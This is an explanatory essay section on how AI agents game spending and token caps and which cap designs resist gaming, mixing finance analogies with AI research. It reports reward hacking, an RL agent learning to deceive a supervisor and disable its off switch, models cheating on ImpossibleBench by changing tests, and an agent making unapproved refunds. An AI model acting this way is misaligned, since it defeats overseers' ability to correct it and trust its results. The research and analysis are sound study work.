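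Training may explain why Sonnet 4.5 reacted to its limit. Cognition noticed that the model ran fewer actions in parallel as its context window filled up, and suspects that it learned in training how much text its actions produce. In Ramp's experiment, by contrast, a token counter in the prompt made no meaningful difference to how the agents worked.

Imitation is another possible cause. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the same model by its developer, Anthropic. The researchers chose 171 words for emotions, including "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling each one. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally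 neutral text. The resulting pattern for "desperate" makes the model more likely to produce words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt".

The researchers checked whether such patterns affect behavior by measuring the model's preferences among 64 activities. The model tended to prefer activities that more strongly activated the "blissful" pattern (a correlation of 0.71) and to rank lower those that more strongly activated "hostile" (−0.74). Because such correlations could arise even if the patterns had no influence on the choice, the researchers also steered the model by adding a pattern to its internal activations while it processed some of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the preference scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. For comparison, the most popular activities scored more than 2,400 points and some of the least popular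 fewer than 600.

Sofroniew and colleagues also report that changing the model's internal emotion patterns changed how often it engaged in reward hacking, or getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. They suggest that the model learned from human writing how emotions affect people and draws on this when it plays an assistant, but they don't claim that it feels anything. This is more direct evidence of imitation than the gamblers' phrases in the slot-machine games, because the researchers changed the patterns directly.

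Steering shows what a pattern can do when researchers add it artificially. A token limit might also activate the "desperate" pattern in ordinary use, but seeing the pattern appear under a limit would again show only a correlation. Researchers could test this better by telling the model it has more or fewer tokens left, then checking whether suppressing the pattern prevents the shortcuts.

An accurate token counter could help distinguish between the explanations. If Sonnet 4.5 hurries only because it underestimates how many tokens it has left, showing it the true number should stop the unnecessary shortcuts. If it is imitating people under pressure, a low number might still make it hurry, even when the remaining work needs very few tokens.

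## How caps are gamed, and cap designs that resist it

An agent games a cap when it raises its capped score in a way that lowers the principal's true result. The agent in the first section did this when it gave up a safe $10 for a $100 coin toss. On average, the toss raised its score from $10 to $30 but lowered the principal's result from $10 to zero. An agent can game a cap without intending harm or even representing the cap. Gaming is different from the problem in the previous section, where several language models wasted money or tokens through poor arithmetic or planning.

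That agent needed only a floor under its score to game the cap. Other kinds of gaming depend on the rules around the cap, such as who gets a new budget, how many accounts an agent can have, which costs count and when the budget period ends.

### Four routes around a cap

An agent that can exit and re-enter can stop its past losses from counting against it. Suppose a hedge fund falls from its high-water mark of $100 million to $80 million. The manager earns no performance fee for bringing it back to $100 million. If he closes it and raises $80 million for a new fund, he earns a 20% fee on the same $20 million gain, or $4 million. A client who stayed with him throughout has made no overall gain but still pays a share of that fee.

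Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2020), in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, estimated what investors in nearly 6,000 funds paid between 1995 and 2016. The contracts set an average performance fee of 19.0% of profits, but investors paid 49.6% of their combined profits. Funds that closed after losses account for 5.4 points of the gap, and investors who withdrew after losses for another 8.4. Not all of this is gaming, since some managers close a failing fund because their clients are leaving. An agent that gets a fresh budget and a clean record after going broke is in the same position as the manager with a new fund. (The influence limiter, described earlier, reduces the damage from re-entry by giving each new account very little influence.)

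Splitting bets across accounts is profitable because a gain in one account no longer cancels a loss in another. Suppose an agent bets $100 on each of two independent coin tosses. In a single account with a floor of −$40, the average score is (200 + 0 + 0 − 40)/4 = $40. In two accounts with floors of −$20, each toss averages (100 − 20)/2 = $40, for a total of $80. The combined floor is still −$40 and the true average is still zero. Splitting also gets around an exposure cap that applies to each account separately, because an agent that can stake $40 from each of five accounts can stake $200 on one event.

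Splitting accounts for the largest part of the hedge fund gap, about 15 points, because investors can't offset one fund's losses with another's gains. In 2008 the funds lost $147.1 billion before fees, but investors still paid $4.4 billion in performance fees. Ben-David and colleagues point out that this gives firms a reason to run several funds instead of one.

Companies can split risks by placing a dangerous activity in a subsidiary with few assets. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Toxic emissions by those subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in pollution control, not because they produced more. Shavell's model predicts this lack of care. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical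 corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* links each extra layer of corporate hierarchy to 39% more toxic emissions. This association may not be causal, since companies with dirtier businesses may be more inclined to add layers.

An agent can also stay under a cap by shifting the burden to something the cap doesn't measure. An agent with a token limit might skip its tests and leave a person to find the errors. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes a simple case in which trainers rewarded a model for staying under a token limit, and it learned to give very short answers that met the limit but were unhelpful.

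In public procurement, officials can keep a contract below a threshold by adding part of its cost later. In Colombia, contracts above a certain value must go to tender. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) reports that 48.9% of contracts priced just below the threshold were later increased in value, compared with 44.1% of those just above it. An increase of more than a few percent takes a contract from just below the threshold to above it, but by then officials have already chosen the supplier without a tender. The gap between the two rates is modest, and many contracts on both sides of the threshold grow for ordinary reasons.

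An agent has more reason to gamble at the end of a budget period. Suppose it earns $10 a day from safe work and may take the $100 coin toss once a month. If it loses the toss, it uses up its $40 allowance and must stop until the next month. The toss scores $30 on average, which is $20 more than a day's safe work. But with ten days left, the agent also has an even chance of losing $100 in later earnings, an average loss of $50. It does best to wait until the last day, when being stopped costs it nothing.

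Government departments have a similar incentive to use up their budgets before they expire, though they spend the leftover money rather than gamble with it. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) found that US federal procurement spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. Year-end information technology projects also had substantially lower quality ratings.

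### Selecting the winners

A designer can reward gambling by keeping the agents with the best results. Suppose 100 agents each stake $100 on a 10% chance of receiving $800. The bet returns $80 on average, so each agent can expect to lose $20. About ten agents win and make $700 each, while the rest lose $100 each, so the group loses about $2,000. If the designer copies only the ten best, the next generation will consist entirely of gamblers. An agent that had earned a safe $10 would rank below all ten.

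Contests ranked by results also encourage extreme performance. *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (2024) contrasts this incentive in an investment competition with the position of most professional investment managers, whose clients expect them to stay close to a benchmark.

A second trial would expose the ten winners, because on average only one of them would win again. Repeated trials are much less effective at exposing an agent that usually wins a little and occasionally loses everything. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, show how a manager with no skill can add 10% a year to a fund's return by selling options, which are in effect insurance against unlikely events. If the options are fairly priced, the fund has a 1/1.1, or about 91%, chance of surviving each year and is otherwise wiped out. Its chance of surviving ten years in a row is 1/1.1¹⁰, or about 39%.

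About 39 of 100 such managers would therefore have a perfect ten-year record. That is the maximum under Ville's inequality, since ten years of 10% gains multiply the money by 2.6. If the fund starts with $100 million and charges the usual 2% of assets and 20% of profits, an unskilled manager can expect more than $40 million in fees over the decade. A high-water mark doesn't reduce these fees, because the fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses.

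### Many small caps and one large loss

Small caps on individual agents can still allow a large loss if the agents fail together. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a $500 budget and a 1% chance of losing all of it. The average total loss is $5,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than 25 agents fail is below 1 in 10,000. If all the agents fail on the same input, the average is the same, but there is a 1% chance of losing the whole $500,000.

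Agents built on the same language model are far from independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents that shared a model. With a correlation of ρ, *N* agents provide as much diversification as

*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten agents therefore count as about 1.4, and even an unlimited number would count as only about 1.5. These were errors in answering forecasting questions, so failures that cost money could be more or less correlated.

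The agents can also worsen each other's losses. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) points out that agents trading in the same market change the conditions the others respond to, so shared errors can build up over time.

Using several different models should reduce this risk. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) recommends doing so and adding conventional programs whose behavior doesn't depend on a language model. A cap on the group's total spending is a firmer limit, but one faulty agent could then use up everyone's allowance. The principal can prevent this by also keeping the individual caps.

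### What training teaches an agent about its wrapper

Whether an agent learns to get around a wrapper depends partly on the learning algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies wrappers that sometimes replace the agent's chosen action with another. Evolution strategies, which try variations of a policy and favor those with the highest total reward, adapt fully to such a wrapper.

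Q-learning ignores a wrapper that limits the agent's stakes. It estimates the value of each action the agent actually carries out, and assumes the agent will be free to take the best action at the next step. If the wrapper replaces a $60 stake with a $40 one, Q-learning credits the result to the $40 stake. It never learns that asking for $60 gets only $40, so it has no incentive to get around the limit. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning ends with the policy that would be best if the wrapper didn't exist, provided the agent keeps carrying out every action in every situation.

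A related algorithm, Sarsa, values the next step by the action the agent will take there instead of by the best one. If Sarsa uses the action the agent chose, it ignores the wrapper, as Q-learning does. If Sarsa uses the action the wrapper allowed, it learns to avoid situations in which the wrapper will interfere, but still ignores the wrapper when choosing its current action.

The main experiment let an agent do a task in simulation or for real. Both versions had a flaw it could exploit. Honest work scored 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw added 1 point. Before any real task, a supervisor simulated the agent. If the agent exploited the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent scored −3.

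| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, and Sarsa with chosen actions | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it | −3 |
| Sarsa with allowed actions | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Would try to exploit it | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Works honestly | Exploits the flaw | 3 |

Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. The algorithm that was best at maximising reward had learned to deceive the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning may be preferable here despite its low score, because its attempts to exploit the flaw are obvious.

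Ignoring modifications has a drawback too. In another test, Q-learning left its off switch alone, while evolution strategies learned to disable theirs. But Q-learning also walked over a bottle of whisky that made many of its later actions random, because it ignored that modification too.

These results apply less directly to forced stops because a stop usually changes the agent's situation instead of replacing its action. Even Q-learning can therefore learn what leads to a stop. The proofs also cover only learners that keep a separate estimate for every action in every situation, not neural networks. Langlois and Everitt didn't test common methods for training language models, such as PPO. Those methods make a chosen action more likely if a high reward follows, whatever the wrapper did in between, so they would probably behave more like evolution strategies.

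An agent that can see its balance can adapt to it much better. In *SeqRoute*, Xu, Zheng and Wang (2026) trained a router that picks a small or a large language model for each turn of a conversation. The large model costs ten times as much per token, and all the turns share one budget. Conversations usually have no more than four turns. To teach the router about running out, they replayed recorded conversations under five hypothetical budgets. They deducted 5 points if the router went bankrupt and gave 1 point for the best possible answer.

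They then trained a second router without the remaining budget as an input. They also tested both routers with a penalty proportional to cost, which each router subtracted before choosing.

| Price per unit of cost | Bankrupt, balance visible | Bankrupt, balance hidden | Large model used, balance visible | Large model used, balance hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.3% | 34.1% | 39.3% | 58.5% |
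| 0.0001 | 7.2% | 19.6% | 5.6% | 35.6% |
| 0.0005 | 0.3% | 7.6% | 0.1% | 11.9% |

Without a price, only the router that could see its balance used the large model less as the money ran down. The price made both routers spend less. It almost eliminated bankruptcy for the router that could see its balance, but only by making that router nearly stop using the large model.

A simple rule that chose the large model whenever the remaining budget per turn could cover it went bankrupt in 0.1% of conversations, less often than the learned router without a price. Always using the small model was just as safe and scored the same overall, at about a quarter of the cost. The experiment is therefore better evidence about bankruptcy than about whether a router can save money for the questions that need it.

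Seeing the balance made this router careful because bankruptcy carried a large penalty on top of the lost budget. Without that penalty, it would have had little to lose when its balance was low, and it could have used the same information to gamble, like the agent in the coin game.

### Making the agent count its losses and spending

Cap designs can resist gaming by changing what the agent gains from gaming the cap or by removing some of the agent's options. Each design leaves other problems unsolved.

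| Remedy | Effect on the agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss in the score, capped payment | Large losses count in full | Costs that nobody measures |
| Bond | It has more to lose | Losses larger than the bond |
| Price on spending | Every unit saved has value | One very expensive run |
| Graded penalty before the stop | It has a reason to finish early | Rushed work on hard tasks |
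| Limit on each action | It can't take the largest risks | Many small actions |
| Longer horizon | It has a future to protect | Re-entry under a new name |
| Option to report failure | It has an alternative to cheating | Giving up too soon |

The most direct remedy is to cap the payment but not the score. If the agent loses $100 under a $40 liability limit, whoever is liable pays $40, but the agent's score falls by the full $100. The risky job then averages zero again, so the agent takes the safe one. A company can't easily treat a human manager this way, because his score is his pay, but lowering a software agent's score costs its owner nothing.

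To score the full loss, the principal has to measure all of it, including any part that appears after the run has stopped. Rare, very large losses can also make training unstable, though rescaling the rewards can help. No published experiment seems to compare capped and full scores under the same limit on payments. SeqRoute's bankruptcy penalty is a rough version of full scoring, because it is the same however far the router overspends. Such a penalty has to be exempt from the floor, since making it heavier changes nothing if the floor applies to it.

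A bond gives a person or company more to lose. If the $40 limit comes with a $50 bond, a lost toss costs $90, so the risky job averages $5 and the safe job is better again. The bond has to be large enough to change which job is better, and it ties up money that its owner could use elsewhere.

Foster and Young show that this second cost can defeat the purpose of the bond. Suppose a skilled manager can multiply money by 2.6 in ten years and must post a $10 million bond. He gives up about $16 million that he could have earned by investing that money, so he needs at least that much in fees. An unskilled manager who imitates his returns has a 39% chance of collecting the same fees and a 61% chance of losing the bond, so he also breaks even when the fees are about $16 million. Any bond that deters unskilled, risk-neutral managers therefore deters skilled ones too. This argument may not apply to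 software agents, which usually have no other use for the money, although the companies that run them do.

A price on spending affects the agent long before it reaches a limit. Researchers often set up such problems as constrained decision processes, in which the agent maximises its reward while keeping its average cost within a budget. The trainer subtracts a price λ for each unit of cost and adjusts it as training goes on:

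new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − budget)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the agent overspends and falls while it underspends. Mathematicians call λ a Lagrange multiplier. At the best solution, it equals the extra reward that one more unit of budget would bring.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a factory that can use clean or dirty energy and has a carbon budget of 31.35 units. A learner with no price on emissions emitted 99 units. When an adjustable price, λ, was added, it settled at about 1.40, close to the theoretical value of 1.20.

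A price reduces the incentive to use up leftover money, but the budget then applies to the average run. An agent could average $50 by spending nothing on half its runs and $100 on the other half. According to *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026), the price also responds to past violations, so costs tend to swing above and below the budget. A principal who can't afford one very expensive run still needs a hard stop.

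In some problems, no fixed weight on the constraints produces the right behavior. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much of the rest as possible in the corridor between them. The robot can stay in a room but not in the corridor. Suppose it earns 1 point for each step in the corridor and λ points for each step in either room.

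If λ is below 1, the robot does best to return to the corridor after every step in a room, so it spends only half its time in the two rooms combined. If λ is above 1, it does best to stay in one room forever. At exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so the robot has no reason to choose the right one. Using a different λ for each room doesn't solve the problem either.

The solution is to keep adjusting the weight on each room's requirement while the robot works, and to show the robot the current weights. When it neglects a room, that room's weight rises until the robot goes there. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this meets the requirements in the long run, with a reward close to the best possible. The earlier *Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes* (2019) found that showing an agent the current state of its constraint often cut its rate of violations by almost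 half or more.

A hard cap shared between several tasks can also give an agent a reason to use less of the budget on each one. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), a model had to solve three problems with a total of 5,120 tokens. It was not penalised for using tokens within that limit, but a long answer to the first problem left fewer for the others.

### Softer stops, smaller actions and ways out

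A graded penalty gives the agent a reason to finish before it reaches a hard stop. Evidence from language models suggests that such a penalty can save tokens, but that a poorly designed one can reduce accuracy. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a fixed penalty for every reasoning step produced the shortest answers but substantially reduced accuracy, especially on hard problems. Spreading one penalty evenly over the steps gave 46.3% accuracy with an average of 5,499 tokens, while an adaptive penalty gave 46.5% with 4,367 tokens.

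Length alone is a poor measure of waste. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that a short answer may be concise or may be a guess, and that rewarding an exact length encourages repetition. It recommends penalising only excess length and checking quality separately. These studies tested token use, so they don't show whether a graded penalty stops an agent from gambling as it nears its limit. A warning that goes only to a person has even less effect on the agent's incentives. For example, the company system in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) emails the user at 90% of the allowance and blocks further use at 100%.

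A limit on each action removes the largest risks without changing the agent's objective. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a support agent by asking it for a $1,200 refund 60 times. With a $500 refund limit, no refund above $500 went through. When the agent had a tool with no limit, it made a refund in 54 of 60 trials. But the limited agent tried to refund more than $500 only once, so the limit itself had little to block.

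In nine of the limited trials, the agent made a partial refund that the customer had not agreed to. Those refunds were within the limit but still wrong, and preventing them would have required a separate approval rule. An agent could also get around a limit on single actions by splitting a large payment, such as paying out $1,200 in three refunds of $400, unless the system also tracks the total.

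A longer horizon makes the agent protect its future, but the horizon may have to be much longer. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* estimates that the number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the value of the agent's position divided by how much the safer action improves its chance of surviving the next round. If the safer action improves that chance by 1 percentage point instead of 10, the agent needs about ten times as many extra rounds.

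Postponing rewards is less effective if the agent can hide its risks. If Foster and Young's unskilled manager receives his performance fee only after ten years, he gets about $43 million if the fund survives. The paper gives $43 million as his average payment, but the fund has only a 39% chance of surviving that long, so the average is about $17 million. That is still a large payment for a manager who adds no value, and he also collects management fees during those years.

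One remedy for expiring budgets is to let the agent keep what it doesn't spend. Liebman and Mahoney analyse the benefits of this for government departments. An agent with a $500 monthly allowance would then have less reason to waste money on the last day, but after a year of spending nothing it could lose $6,000 at once. A ceiling on the balance would limit that risk, though an agent at the ceiling would again have a reason to spend.

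An agent that can't finish its task also needs an acceptable way to report this. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave language models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions. The instructions took priority, so a model could pass the tests only by cheating, for example by changing a test or writing code that recognised it. Allowing models up to ten submissions raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

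The researchers then let the models end the run by flagging the task for a person. On one set of software tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on ordinary tasks fell only slightly. The models had not been trained with a reward for flagging, so the change may have come from the clearer instructions rather than a new incentive.

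These tasks had a limit on attempts but no money at stake, so the effect on agents that are running out of budget is unknown. The replays by Lin and colleagues suggest that stopping hopeless runs early can save many tokens, but if the reward for reporting failure is too high, the agent will give up on tasks it could have finished. The principal can check some of the abandoned tasks to see whether the agent is giving up too easily, but this may mean paying for work on impossible tasks.
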